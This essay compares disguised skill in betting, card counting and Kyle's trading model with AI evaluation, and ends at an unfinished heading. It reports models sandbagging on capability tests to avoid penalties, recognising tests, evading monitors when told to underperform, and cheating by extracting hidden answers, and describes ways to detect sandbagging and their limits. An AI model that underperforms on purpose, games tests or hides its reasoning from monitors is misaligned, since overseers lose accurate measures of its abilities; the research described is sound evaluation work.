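Bettors who use proxy accounts lose less money on bad bets, but it becomes unclear whose skill the records measure. If a bettor spreads 4,400 bets evenly over ten accounts, each has only 440. A 3% edge over 440 even-money bets typically produces a return only 0.6 standard errors above zero, so no single account's results look unusual. A researcher who later studied the accounts would see ten slightly successful customers instead of one very successful one, and would credit the account holders with skill they may not have.

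Card counters disguise themselves with *cover plays*, which are bets or playing decisions they know to be wrong. MacDonald's counter, who bets A$25 on unfavourable hands and at least A$500 on favourable ones, gains about A$58 per 100 hands. If the counter raises the bet to A$500 on five of the unfavourable hands, the extra money staked loses about 0.75%, or A$18. This reduces the gain to A$40 and the return from 0.54% to 0.30%. The cover plays are worthwhile if they let the counter play at least 45% longer before a casino steps in.

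A counter could instead cap bets at A$500. That would cost more, about A$40 of the A$58, because counters place their largest bets on the best hands.

### Kyle's informed trader

An informed trader has a similar reason to hold back, even when nobody can ban them. A large buy order suggests the buyer knows something, so the market maker raises the price. Kyle (1985), in *Continuous Auctions and Insider Trading*, worked out how much such a trader should buy.

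In the one-period version, one trader knows what a share will turn out to be worth. Other people, called *noise traders*, buy and sell for unrelated reasons. The market maker sees only the total of all the orders and sets a price equal to the share's expected value given that total. The trader's order x and the price p are then:

x = β(v − p₀), where β = σᵤ ÷ σᵥ

p = p₀ + λ(x + u), where λ = σᵥ ÷ (2σᵤ)

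Here v is the share's true value, p₀ is the best estimate of v before trading, and u is the noise traders' net order. The variables v and u are normally distributed, with standard deviations σᵥ and σᵤ. Each extra share bought raises the price by λ.

Suppose the best public estimate of the share's value is $100, with a standard deviation of $4, and the noise traders' net order has a standard deviation of 1,000 shares. Then β is 250 shares per dollar, and λ is $2 per 1,000 shares. A trader who knows the share is worth $104 could buy 2,000 shares, but that would raise the average price to $104 and leave no profit. The best order is 1,000 shares, which raises the average price to $102 and gives an expected profit of $2,000.

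In general, the trader's expected profit is x(v − p₀ − λx), because each extra share raises the price of all the others. Profit is largest when x = (v − p₀) ÷ (2λ), half the order that would bring the price to the true value. *Strategic trade models of asymmetric information* shows how to find the λ at which the market maker breaks even on average.

At that λ, the informed order varies exactly as much as the noise traders' order, so half the variance of the total comes from information. The price therefore removes half of the initial uncertainty about the share:

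variance of v after trading = σᵥ² ÷ 2

In the example, the variance falls from 16 to 8, but the standard deviation falls by only 29%, from $4 to $2.83.

In Kyle's model, the price reveals half of the informed trader's private information, however much noise trading there is. If the noise traders' orders double in size, the informed trader can double theirs behind what Kyle calls "camouflage" and make twice the profit.

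With many rounds of trading, the informed trader splits the order into small pieces and reveals the information gradually. As the rounds become more frequent, the model approaches continuous trading, in which the price reaches the true value by the end of the day. The trader's expected profit under continuous trading is twice what it would be in a single round with the same total noise trading.

These results assume a single informed trader who doesn't mind risk. Several traders with the same information would compete to use it first, so the price would reveal more of it.

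### Why penalised results give a lower bound

In the one-period example, the trader earns $2 a share from information worth $4 a share. The bettor who places random bets shows a return of 0.5% instead of 3%, and the card counter shows 0.30% instead of 0.54%. Participants can choose to perform below their ability but not above it. A record made where skill is penalised therefore gives a lower bound on skill, once the analyst has allowed for luck and confirmed who made the decisions.

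No standard correction turns the bound into an estimate. The recorded returns in these three cases are one-half, one-sixth and a little over half of what they would have been without disguise, and an outsider wouldn't know which fraction applied. Even in Kyle's model, where the fraction is known, doubling every price movement would be a mistake. The price averages $102 when the share is worth $104, but because noise traders cause some of the rises, the share is worth only $102 on average when the price is $102.

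### AI tests in which a high score has a cost

AI developers test whether their models have dangerous skills, such as hacking, and may restrict or retrain a model that scores too high. *Sandbagging* is deliberate underperformance on such a test. Researchers study it by giving a model the same questions with and without a stated penalty for doing well.

Apollo Research, which tests AI models for deception, reported an early case of AI models hiding skill in December 2024. The models read a document about what would happen to them, then did arithmetic. Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet got 99% of the answers right when a high score carried no penalty. It got 34% right when it had read that developers would remove the arithmetic skills of any model scoring above 50%.

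Chaudhary (2026), in *Finding Ceiling of Evaluation-Awareness*, ran a similar test on three other models from that period. In the control condition, the models read in the document that they would lose skills if they scored low. With a simple warning, they read that they would lose skills if they scored above 50%. Another AI model then rewrote the warning up to ten times to make it more persuasive, and Chaudhary tested the most effective version on a larger set of questions.

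| Model | Test | Control | Simple warning | Rewritten warning |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.5 Haiku | Arithmetic | 99.8% | 99.7% | 26.5% |
| GPT-4o mini | Arithmetic | 97.8% | 97.8% | 4.0% |
| Llama 3.3 70B | Arithmetic | 98.2% | 93.8% | 8.3% |
| Claude 3.5 Haiku | Science questions | 80.3% | 80.8% | 57.3% |
| GPT-4o mini | Science questions | 81.8% | 78.8% | 68.2% |
| Llama 3.3 70B | Science questions | 73.5% | 72.2% | 33.3% |

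With 600 questions per condition, the simple warning's only clear effect in the table is a 4.4-point drop in Llama's arithmetic score. The rewritten warnings had large effects on all three models. The models opened the document in every trial, so the difference came from its wording. But Chaudhary selected each rewritten warning because it lowered scores, so the results show how far a determined person can lower a model's score, rather than how often models underperform when nobody is trying to make them.

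The models also wrote out their reasoning before answering, and this reasoning often described a plan to fail. But on 78% of the science questions that GPT-4o mini had answered correctly in the control condition, its reasoning under the rewritten warning showed an intention to underperform, yet it still gave the right answer.

To check that the reasoning caused the wrong answers, Chaudhary replaced it with the model's reasoning from the control condition. This restored the correct answer in 99.3% of 2,419 cases. The evidence is weaker than it looks, because the replacement text already contained a correct solution and would probably have restored the right answer even if the document had confused the model.

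### How to tell sandbagging from failure

Chaudhary dropped a fourth model, Gemini 2.0 Flash, after it scored 0% on two tests. It seemed to be failing to produce valid answers rather than deliberately giving bad ones. Llama also scored 0% on a programming test, but its reasoning described the mistakes it planned to make. Telling the two cases apart required evidence other than the scores.

A score below what guessing would achieve is one possible sign of hidden skill. Clinicians use this to detect patients who fake memory loss. On 50 questions with two options each, someone who remembers nothing should get about 25 right. A patient who gets only 15 is nearly three standard errors below that, and has probably recognised the right answers and avoided them. GPT-4o mini's 4% in arithmetic is low enough to suggest that it did the same.

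The absence of a below-chance score is weak evidence that no skill is being hidden. In *Below-Chance Blindness*, Cacioli (2026) told three small models to underperform on ten-option questions, where guessing would score 10%. None of the 12 combinations of model and subject scored significantly below that level, even when refusals were counted as wrong answers. Two of the models mostly ignored the instruction. The third, Llama 3 8B, lost much of its accuracy by choosing the fifth or sixth option 58% of the time, whatever the question. In physics, it scored 33 points higher than normal when the fifth option was correct.

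Two of the models could avoid right answers when given the more precise instruction to choose the option least likely to be correct, scoring as low as 2.4% and 3.0%. Cacioli suggests that a shift in which letters a model chooses may be a better warning sign for models of this size. The follow-up *Option-Order Randomisation Reveals a Distributional Position Attractor in Prompted Sandbagging* (2026) argues that such a shift could reveal sandbagging even when the model's accuracy looks like that of an honest, weaker model.

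Scores bunched just below a threshold are another sign that a participant is hiding skill. In a test from *Propensities Please* (2026), the model reads a note saying that it has answered 10 questions correctly and that researchers will remove certain skills from any model that gets more than 10 right. Suppose researchers ran a 20-question test with that threshold 100 times. A model that knew half the answers would score above 10 in about 41 of the runs. If it never did, and usually scored 9 or 10, it would probably be controlling its score. Researchers could check by raising the threshold to 15, which should raise the scores of a model that was hiding skill but not those of a weak one.

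Scores bunch just below a threshold only if models underperform no more than they need to. In arithmetic, Chaudhary's models scored far below the 50% threshold in the simple warning, so checking only for scores of 48% or 49% would have missed them.

The most direct evidence of hidden skill is a rise in the score when researchers remove the stated penalty, but the rise must be larger than chance would produce. With a different set of 100 questions in each condition and scores near 50%, the standard error of the difference is about 7 points, so chance could easily produce a rise of 5 points. Using the same questions in both conditions reduces this noise. Researchers also need a control document of similar length and tone, because an alarming message might lower a model's score by distracting it.

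### A blind test of the detection methods

These comparisons are easiest when researchers know what the model can do. In *Auditing Games for Sandbagging*, Taylor, Black and colleagues (2025) tested whether outsiders could detect underperformance without that knowledge. The UK AI Security Institute, a government body, ran the project with researchers from FAR.AI and Anthropic.

One team prepared five models for another team to test. It trained two of them to underperform on some tests unless the input contained a hidden password, and it gave some of the five odd habits, such as switching languages, to confuse the testers. The first team could use the password to prove that the two underperforming models still had the skill. Each had to score at least 10 points higher with the password on at least one test.

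The testers had 160 person-hours to read the models' answers, try different prompts and examine the models' internal activity. They classified only one of the five models correctly, while random guessing would have got two or three right on average. They suspected all three honest models and wrote that "the only model that should be deployed" was one of the two sandbaggers.

One of the models that were not sandbagging was a small model that the first team had padded to look larger. Its scores were low for its apparent size, and the testers put the chance that it was sandbagging at 95%. Without an independent measure of ability, testers can mistake a weak participant for a strong one that is hiding its skill.

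In a second round, the testers could also train the models. A single worked example of a correct answer sharply raised one sandbagger's scores, so the testers changed their verdict on it and now had two models classified correctly. They ran out of time to try this on every test, but later analysis suggested it would have exposed the other sandbagger too.

Training sometimes raised the honest models' scores as well, so a rise after training doesn't prove that a model was sandbagging. Someone who only wants to know what a model can do can train it on a correct example and use the higher score, whether or not it was sandbagging. Taylor and colleagues recommend this for now. The example has to come from the same kind of task, because training on other tasks didn't work. The method may be less effective against a model that sandbags on its own than against one that researchers have trained to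 respond to a password.

### Models that recognise tests

A test with a stated penalty is hard to disguise as ordinary work. *Evaluation Awareness*, a set of notes on Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview, reports that the model showed the clearest signs of recognising a test in extreme scenarios and in those that made the test obvious, such as when researchers told it they were assessing it for sandbagging.

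A model that recognises tests can also make a safety measure look more effective than it is. In September 2025, OpenAI and Apollo reported that a new form of training reduced covert actions, which include sandbagging, from 13% of test runs to 0.4% in OpenAI's o3 model. The trained model also recognised tests more often, and further experiments showed that recognising a test itself reduced covert actions. Some of the improvement may therefore disappear when the model doesn't think it is being tested.

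Newer models mention being tested quite often. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026), the safety report for that model, describes a simulation based on 54,218 tasks that staff had given earlier models. GPT-6 Astra's reasoning showed awareness of being evaluated in 9.6% of these tasks, compared with 2.8% for its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol. In Apollo's more artificial scenarios, the rate was 41.1% at one high reasoning setting and 50.6% at the maximum. Apollo concluded that low rates of misbehaviour in its tests were not substantial evidence about the model either way.

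OpenAI checked whether GPT-6 Astra behaved better in the simulation because it recognised that it was being tested. Serious misbehaviour was 53% less common than with GPT-5.6 Sol overall, and about 57% less common in the tasks where neither model's reasoning mentioned a test, which is evidence against stated recognition as the explanation. But a model may recognise a test without writing it down, and the comparison rests on only 34 serious cases for one model and 73 for the other. OpenAI also found that when researchers instructed GPT-6 Astra to underperform, it could do so without its monitors noticing, so innocent-looking reasoning is weaker evidence than it used to be.

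Recognising a test can make a model look worse, too. The UK AI Security Institute gave GPT-6 Astra simulated hacking exercises in which internet access seemed to have been left on by accident. The model took malicious actions against outside targets in 60 of 499 runs when the instructions didn't mention the internet, and in 2 of 500 when they more explicitly ruled it out. The model often considered that the environment might be fake. If it attacked only because it had correctly concluded that the environment was fake, the test overstates what it would do to real systems.

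### Where the comparison with bettors fails

Bettors hide skill to make money, and this limits how much they can hide. Someone who placed enough bad bets to cancel their profit would have no reason to bet. Kyle's trader also has to trade to profit, which reveals half of what they know. An AI model loses nothing by answering wrongly, and Llama's score on the programming test fell from 87% to zero. A lower bound from an AI test that penalises skill can therefore be much further below true skill than one from a betting account.

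The models' motive is also less clear than a bettor's. A bettor has usually seen sportsbooks limit winners and has their own money at stake, while the models in these experiments had only the researchers' description of the penalty. *Propensities Please* also gave the model its goal and told it to underperform, so a low score there shows that the model can follow such an instruction, not that it would underperform without one.

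The case most like a card counter's cover play came from a test with no stated penalty for a high score. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Mythos Preview reports that the model found a way to cheat on a task, wavered between several answers, and submitted one that looked less suspicious. The motive stated in its reasoning was to avoid suspicion of cheating, rather than to seem less capable. A counter who makes a bad bet in front of a pit boss also wants to avoid suspicion, but is hiding real skill rather than a shortcut. The model's most suspicious answer would have overstated its ability, so the lower score may have been the more accurate one.

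## Which AI models, runs and questions reach the published results

Even when an AI model performs as well as it can on a test, the published results may misrepresent it. Developers decide which models to release and which requests those models will answer. Testers choose the questions and decide which attempts count. A company may also test several versions of a model and publish only the best score. Some of these decisions make AI look weaker than it is, and others make it look stronger.

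### Models that few people can use

In April 2026, Anthropic released Claude Mythos Preview only to selected organisations that protect important software, because it was unusually good at hacking. The public got a model of the same class, Claude Fable 5, nine weeks later. Anyone who followed only public models during those weeks would have underestimated how capable the best AI was.

Two well-known records of AI progress mostly cover public models. Arena, a website that ranks models by users' votes, lists only generally available models, according to its *Live and Community-Driven LLM Evaluation*. METR, a nonprofit that tests AI models, publishes *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*, which estimates the length of tasks each model can complete. METR cautions readers not to treat it as a complete record of the most capable models.

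The research group Epoch AI combined about 15 hacking benchmarks into one index in *Are Mythos’ cyber capabilities overhyped?* (2026). Mythos Preview was about seven months ahead of the trend since early 2025, while OpenAI's GPT-5.5 was about three months ahead. Leaving out Mythos Preview would therefore have understated the best model's hacking ability by about four months of progress. The 90% confidence intervals are wide, at 3 to 13 months for Mythos Preview and 1 to 5 for GPT-5.5.

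The published scores for Mythos Preview understated its lead over GPT-5.5. Some came from an earlier, weaker version that performed about as well as GPT-5.5. Others came from tests on which both models were close to the maximum score, which hid any larger gap between them, just as a betting limit hides how much a bettor would have staked.

Results from the selected users are hard to interpret too. In May, 21 notable organisations, many with access to Mythos Preview, recorded 262% more serious software flaws than the 2025 average. But Anthropic had committed up to $100 million in free use of its models, so the organisations may have found more flaws because they searched more. In curl, which is heavily checked software, Mythos Preview found one minor flaw and raised four false alarms.

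Restricted models often appear in published results, which makes this kind of exclusion easier to correct than a sportsbook's. Sportsbooks don't publish what a customer whose bets they limited would have won at normal stakes. By contrast, the UK AI Security Institute tested Mythos Preview while the public had no access to it. *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview’s cyber capabilities* reports that the model took over a simulated company network in 3 of 10 attempts and completed an average of 22 of the 32 steps.

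Developers also have a different motive from sportsbooks. Anthropic restricted Mythos Preview to prevent attacks, even though this meant giving up sales. The motives are more alike when developers block *distillation*, which means using one model's answers to train another. Anthropic says it blocks distillation to stop advanced abilities from spreading without safeguards, but this also protects the company from competitors.

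Outside testers may still depend on the developer for most of their evidence. METR (2026) tested Claude Mythos 5, another restricted model, on 38 of METR's hardest software tasks and couldn't establish an upper limit on the model's ability. For Claude Mythos 5.1, METR (2026) ran only a few tests of its own and relied mainly on information from Anthropic, including scores on 212 benchmarks. Sharing so many scores made it harder for Anthropic to include only flattering ones, but few outsiders could check them.

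A developer may also withhold a model because it behaves badly. In September 2026, Reuters reported that OpenAI had shelved GPT-6.1 Astra because it fell short of the company's standards in alignment tests, which check whether a model acts as its developer intends. Decisions like this make trained models look better behaved than they are as a group. Suppose a company trains ten models. Eight misbehave in 2% of tests and two in 10%. If the company releases only the eight, the published average is 2%, but the average for all ten is 3.6%. The 2% figure is right for customers, but it would mislead someone who wanted to know how often training goes wrong.

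### Answers that safeguards block

Fable 5 is the same underlying model as Mythos 5, but with more safeguards. Separate AI systems called *classifiers* check each request to Fable 5. If they flag it as related to cybersecurity, biology, chemistry or distillation, an older model, Claude Opus 4.8, answers instead, and the user gets a notice. At launch, Anthropic said this happened in fewer than 5% of sessions.

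The share can be much higher in a test of one of those subjects. When Anthropic ran hacking tests with the classifiers set to refuse requests instead of passing them to Opus 4.8, Fable 5 made no progress. Epoch AI lists scores of 36.7% for Mythos 5 and 16.6% for Opus 4.8 on CyScenarioBench, a test of complete cyberattacks. Fable 5 might score near 16.6% on the same test if Opus answered everything, or near zero if the classifiers refused everything, although the underlying model can score 36.7%.

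Suppose a model attempts 1,000 tasks. It solves 600 and fails 250, and its safeguards block the other 150.

| Assumption about the 150 blocked tasks | Calculation | Score |
|---|---|---|
| Count them as failures | 600 ÷ 1,000 | 60% |
| Drop them | 600 ÷ 850 | 70.6% |
| Assume the model could solve them all | 750 ÷ 1,000 | 75% |

The model's ability lies between 60% and 75%, by the same worst-case reasoning used for a sportsbook's missing customers. The 60% score is accurate for the public version, but it is the lowest possible estimate of what the model could do without safeguards.

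Dropping the blocked tasks gives an accurate score only if the model would have solved the same share of them as of the others, about 106 of the 150. If the blocked tasks are unusually hard and the model would have solved only 45, the 70.6% score overstates its true ability, which is 64.5%. The score is too low if the tasks are in a subject where the model excels. For example, if it would have solved 135 of them, its true ability is 73.5%.

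Passing the blocked tasks to a weaker model produces a different kind of error. If the weaker model solves 60 of them, the recorded score is 66%. That is a fair score for the product, but it combines two models' abilities and could be mistaken for either one's.

Testers can calculate these ranges only if they know which tasks the safeguards affected. At launch, Fable 5 also had limits that users couldn't see. The model's system card, quoted by Silicon Canals, said Anthropic would make the model less effective at some work on building advanced language models, without notifying the user. Anthropic estimated that this would affect about 0.03% of traffic.

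Fortune (2026) reported that Anthropic abandoned the hidden limits after AI researchers and others objected. One objection, according to WinBuzzer (2026), was that such limits could distort evaluations. In the example, the 150 affected tasks would look like ordinary failures, so the tester would record 600 successes and 400 failures and have no reason to think the model's ability might be above 60%. Although the limits affected only a small share of traffic, a test of AI research skills could consist almost entirely of affected tasks.

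Safeguards can change a score even when the model stays the same. Anthropic suspended access to Fable 5 and later restored it with a new classifier, which the company acknowledged flagged harmless requests more often during routine coding and debugging. A coding score from before the change may therefore be higher than one from after it.

### Tests with the safeguards off

A developer can keep safeguards from blocking test tasks by giving testers a version of the model without them. The UK AI Security Institute used such versions of three OpenAI models to attack Zero Energy, a simulated company network. According to the institute's *Cyber Testing of GPT-6.2 Astra and GPT-6 Astra* (2026), the network had been through a security review, and its designers had not planted a way in.

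GPT-6.2 Astra broke into the network in all 12 of its runs. GPT-6 Astra succeeded in 11, and an infrastructure problem stopped its twelfth, according to EconoTimes' *OpenAI’s GPT-6.2 Astra Completes All 12 Tests* (2026). The older GPT-5.6 Sol never succeeded. GPT-6.2 Astra's fastest run took 5 hours and 18 minutes and cost about $50 in computing, according to Thesis9's *Can GPT-6.2 Astra Hack a Network on Its Own?* (2026).

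A model with a true success rate of 78% would succeed in all 12 runs about one time in 20, so GPT-6 Astra's 12 successes in 12 runs don't prove that it always succeeds. Leaving out its interrupted run makes little difference, because the cause of the interruption was unrelated to how well the model was doing. Counting that run as a failure would lower the success rate from 100% to 92%.

The results in the AI Security Institute's *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026) are a poor guide to what a member of the public could do with either model. The safeguards were off, no security team was watching the network, and a setup error gave the models a head start. The institute says the results don't reflect performance with safeguards in place.

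Turning the safeguards off is right for measuring the model's ability, and also shows what an attacker could do after getting around them. The test had no defenders, so it is weak evidence of how the models would perform against a company with an alert security team. The head start made the network easier to attack than its designers intended, so the results may overstate the models' ability even against an undefended network.

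### Runs that testers judge to be cheating

A model can pass a test without doing the task. METR (2026) found that GPT-5.6 Sol did this more often than any other public model it had tested with the same software. In one task, the model extracted hidden source code that revealed the expected answer. METR counts a run as cheating if the model improves its score by exploiting a bug in the test or using a method the task forbids.

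METR's main measure is the *50% time horizon*, the length of task that a model should complete half the time. Length here means how long a human expert would need. METR (2026) describes a curve that relates a model's chance of success, p, to the length of the task, t. Rearranging it gives the time horizon, h:

h = t × (p ÷ (1 − p))^(1/β)

Here β measures how quickly the model's success rate falls as tasks get longer. Suppose that on 16-hour tasks, a model succeeds honestly in 40% of runs, cheats in 30% and fails in 30%. The table shows how the horizon in this example changes depending on how cheating is treated, and gives METR's actual estimates for GPT-5.6 Sol.

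| Treatment of cheating runs | Success rate in the example | Horizon if β = 1 | Horizon if β = 0.5 | METR's estimate for GPT-5.6 Sol |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Count as failures | 40% | 10.7 hours | 7.1 hours | 11.3 hours |
| Drop | 57% | 21.3 hours | 28.4 hours | 71 hours |
| Count as successes | 70% | 37.3 hours | 87.1 hours | More than 270 hours |

The highest of METR's three horizon estimates is at least 24 times the lowest. Its standard method counts cheating as failure and gives 11.3 hours (95% confidence interval 5 to 40). Dropping the cheating runs left no data for several long tasks, and the interval ran from 13 to 11,400 hours. METR considers its tasks unreliable for measuring horizons above about 16 hours, and didn't regard any of the three estimates as a robust measurement.

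A run in which the model cheats, like a blocked task, doesn't show whether the model could have succeeded honestly. Counting all cheating runs as failures probably makes the estimate of honest ability too low, while counting them as successes probably makes it too high. Cheating that testers miss also raises the score. METR looks for cheating with software and by hand, and several people review suspicious runs.

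Casinos and card counters also disagree about what counts as skill. A casino may treat counting as abuse, but the counter uses only visible cards and permitted bets. The model that extracted the expected answer was more like a player who uses a hidden camera to see the dealer's cards. It showed some skill at finding weaknesses in software, but not the skill the task was meant to test.

Hacking tests are more like card counting, because finding an unexpected way in is part of the skill. In CyberGym, models must crash a program by using a particular flaw, and a crash through a different flaw counts as a failure. Epoch AI suspects that the instructions don't make this rule clear enough, and cites a report by Anthropic that leading models cause a crash at least 95% of the time when any flaw will do. Zero Energy had no planted route, so models weren't penalised for finding one its designers had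 missed.

Testers also decide how many attempts a model gets. OpenAI counts one of its simulated networks as solved if any of 16 attempts succeeds. A model with a 20% chance of success per attempt would pass this test 97% of the time (1 − 0.8¹⁶). This may be the right measure for an attacker who can keep trying, but it greatly overstates how often a single attempt would succeed.

### Questions chosen because models fail them

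Humanity's Last Exam is a set of about 2,500 expert-written questions that the Center for AI Safety and Scale AI released in 2025. Before accepting a question, the organisers tried it on leading models and generally rejected it if the models could answer it. Every model they tested at launch scored below 10%, partly because the subjects were difficult, but the selection also guaranteed low scores. By November 2025, Google was reporting 37.5% for Gemini 3 Pro.

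Suppose the organisers collect 1,000 questions and remove the 600 that model A answers correctly. Model B also answers 600 of the original questions correctly, including 100 that A got wrong. Model C comes out a year later and answers 800 of them correctly, including 220 that A got wrong.

| Model | Score on all 1,000 questions | Score on the 400 that remain |
|---|---|---|
| A | 60% | 0% |
| B | 60% | 25% |
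| C | 80% | 55% |

The filter makes A look far worse than B, although they are equally good. It also makes progress look faster, because C is 20 points ahead of A on the full set and 55 points ahead on the filtered one. In practice, A would score slightly above zero if it were retested, because models don't always give the same answer twice.

Filtering also raises the share of questions whose official answer is wrong. Suppose 20 of the original 1,000 questions have a wrong official answer, and no model gives that answer. All 20 remain after filtering, so their share rises from 2% to 5%, and even a perfect model can score only 95%.

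Impossible tasks lower scores in the same way. ExploitGym asks models to use each of 898 software flaws to take control of a program, but its creators estimate that only 60% to 70% of the flaws can be used this way. If the true share is 65%, a model that succeeded 400 times would score 45% on the full set but about 69% on the possible tasks.

Other ways of choosing questions favour AI. METR's software tasks have clear instructions and results that a computer can check. METR found that models did worse on messier tasks, and much worse when people judged the work as a whole. The models' time horizons may therefore overstate how much ordinary professional work they can do.

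METR has since added longer and more open-ended tasks. *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026) describes AI capabilities as increasingly hard to measure. In one new task, models had to design tests of AI for METR's researchers to use. METR's staff didn't consider any of the designs useful, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026).

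The human times that METR uses to measure task length are also selected, because they usually include only successful attempts. Suppose two experts finish a task in 4 and 6 hours, and two others give up after 10. METR takes the geometric mean of the successful times, which is 4.9 hours. If the other two would have needed at least 10 hours each, the mean for all four would be at least about 7 hours. Leaving out the unsuccessful attempts makes the task look too short, so a model that completes it looks less capable.

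*Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend* (ErnestScribbler, 2026) found that allowing for failed human attempts raised models' time horizons by 28% to 47%. Another error makes the horizons too long, because METR's experts know less about the background to each task than people who do such work every day, and so take longer. The estimated speed of progress was more reliable. The horizons' doubling time changed by less than 10% in every version of the analysis, since an error that changes all the horizons by the same percentage doesn't affect how fast they grow.

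### Publishing the best of many versions

Private testing can raise published scores. On Arena, a user compares answers from two anonymous models and votes for the better one. The votes produce a rating like those in chess, where a player with a 100-point lead wins about 64% of the time. Singh, Nan and colleagues (2025), in *The Leaderboard Illusion*, found that some companies had tested many versions privately and could publish only the best result. Meta privately tested 27 versions before it released Llama 4.

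The best of several equally good versions, like the best of many unskilled bettors' records, owes its lead to luck. The expected excess in its score is:

bias = standard error of one score × expected maximum of N standard normal values

Between evenly matched models, the standard error is about 11 points after 1,000 votes and 6 points after 3,000. This gives:

| Equally good versions tested | Bias after 1,000 votes each | Bias after 3,000 votes each |
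|---|---|---|
| 2 | 6 points | 4 points |
| 10 | 17 points | 10 points |
| 27 | 22 points | 13 points |
| 50 | 25 points | 14 points |

Singh and colleagues, several of whom worked for the AI developer Cohere, tested the effect by submitting two identical copies of a Cohere model. One scored 1,052 and the other 1,069, with four other models ranked between them. As Arena replied, the difference was within the margin of error, but choosing the higher-scoring copy would still have raised the published score.

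The two sides disagree more about the size of the bias. In one passage, Singh and colleagues report that simulated private testing with ten versions raised the best score by about 100 points, but in another they report a gain of about 50 points with 20 versions. Arena objected that the 100-point figure depended on an arbitrary choice of how much the versions' scores varied. It put the bias at about 11 points after 50 versions and 3,000 votes, which is close to the 14 points in the table. Arena's figure is therefore more plausible for versions that differ only by chance.

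Arena also says that the bias disappears as new votes arrive, but how quickly depends on whether it keeps counting the old votes. If a company chooses a version after 3,000 votes and Arena adds 2,000 new ones, 60% of the bias remains, while none remains if Arena counts only the new votes. Under its April 2026 policy, Arena labels such scores as preliminary until it has enough new votes, but companies can still test several versions privately. Singh and colleagues wanted Arena to publish every score and suggested a limit of about three versions at a time.

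Real differences between versions can have a larger effect. Singh and colleagues also submitted two versions of a larger model, which scored 1,059 and 1,097. The gap is more than two standard errors, so the second version was probably better at winning votes. Arena considers helping companies find their best model a benefit of private testing. When versions really differ, the published score can be accurate, but companies that test more versions have an advantage. A version that wins votes on Arena also isn't necessarily better at other work.

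Arena says that any developer could submit private versions of models for testing, but Singh and colleagues found none from academic laboratories between January and March 2025. They also found that Arena had quietly stopped showing 205 of 243 public models to voters, while officially listing only 47 as retired. With fewer comparisons, those models' scores are less reliable, but not necessarily too high or too low. Arena now publishes a list of all retired models.

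A single version of a model can also have several scores to choose from. ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* reports results on a test in which models have to work out how unfamiliar environments behave. GPT-6 Astra scored 62.7% with the standard software, which let it keep notes, and 99.9% with software that also preserved its earlier reasoning between requests. Either score alone would have been misleading, but ARC Prize published both.

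## What AI systems can show in deployment

After a developer releases a model, other people still decide where it may work. A website can block an *AI agent*, a model that carries out a task step by step using software such as a web browser. A bookmaker can limit an agent's stakes, and a chess site can ban anyone who plays with a computer's help. These decisions all affect the model's track record without changing its abilities.

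### Websites that block agents

Some websites block visitors that seem to be programs. Others show a CAPTCHA, a puzzle meant to be easy for people and hard for software. Researchers who test agents on live sites therefore have to decide how to score tasks the agent had no chance to finish.

*WebFovea* (2026) sorts the results of 100 tasks on live sites, using the agent's best outcome on each task across all runs. The agent answered about 55 correctly. Another 16 tasks were on sites it couldn't reach from the researchers' network, and in 13 the official answer was out of date or used a different definition. Six involved obstacles such as image CAPTCHAs. Only about seven failures came from other gaps in the agent's abilities or from wrong decisions.

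If these groups don't overlap, the agent scored 55% on all the tasks and 65% on the 84 it could reach. It would have scored 71% if it had also solved the other 16. Some of those sites may have been unreachable for reasons unrelated to agents, such as a rule against foreign visitors, so 16% is only a rough estimate of how often sites block agents.

*Back to Basics* (2026) uses a stricter definition. It excludes a site if at least half of the agent's attempts there ended with the agent reporting that the site had blocked it. This rule removed nine sites and 20 tasks (6.7%) from Online-Mind2Web, a set of 300 tasks on live sites. The researchers also removed 107 of the 643 tasks in WebVoyager, an older set, because they were outdated or no agent could complete them from the researchers' network.

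Removing tasks can change a score as much as using a better model can. An agent that solved 85% of the remaining 536 WebVoyager tasks would have solved 456, or 71% of the original 643. *Emergence WebVoyager* (2026) lists published results with a similar gap. The agent Agent-E scored 73.2% on all 643 tasks, counting CAPTCHAs as failures, while OpenAI's Operator scored 87% after an unstated number of tasks were removed. The choice of tasks could explain the whole gap or very little of it. Skyvern 2.0 scored 85.8% with only eight tasks removed, so a high score doesn't require removing many tasks, though its published result omits how the testers treated CAPTCHAs.

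*ClawBench* (2026) examined individual runs to see what had gone wrong. Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.6 failed 26 of 38 runs, and the researchers found anti-bot barriers in eight of the 38. At least 18 of the failures therefore had some other cause. Barriers were also a recurring problem in tasks that were hard for every model, including tasks on the property site Zillow and the job site Indeed.

Sportsbooks limit people for betting well, but websites mostly block agents for being automated. If a site blocks every agent equally often, their scores all fall by the same proportion and their ranking stays the same. But an agent that needs more steps, or a team that runs more tests, may be blocked more often. *Back to Basics* found that bot checks became more common as it sent more requests from one address, so it left two minutes between attempts on the same site.

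### Live sites and copied sites

Researchers can avoid blocking by testing agents on copies of websites that they run themselves. *WebChoreArena* (2025) does this, and also gives results for 70 tasks on real sites:

| Model | Score on copied sites | Score on real sites | Real tasks solved |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 3.4% | 5.7% | 4 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 36.8% | 24.3% | 17 |
| GPT-5 | 48.3% | 31.4% | 22 |

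The two stronger models both scored about a third lower on the real sites. That would happen if sites blocked 35% of the real tasks and the rest were exactly as hard as the copied ones, or if they blocked nothing and the real tasks were harder. The researchers mention that many real sites block agents, so they probably had to choose more permissive ones for their 70 tasks. In that case, the real-site scores would leave out much of the effect of blocking.

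The same problem affects surveys of how common blocking is. *Internal APIs Are All You Need* (2026) found no significant bot detection on 61 of 94 sites, but warns that its sample may favour permissive sites. The study didn't test any sites that block all non-browser traffic.

A cleaner comparison would use the same tasks with and without obstacles. *WAREX* (Kara, Faisal and Nath, 2025) did this for unreliable websites by adding simulated faults to three existing tests, and success rates dropped significantly. Researchers could add simulated blocks the same way to measure how much an agent's performance drops when a site denies it access and how well it recovers, for example by telling the user instead of inventing an answer.

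### Amazon's case against Perplexity

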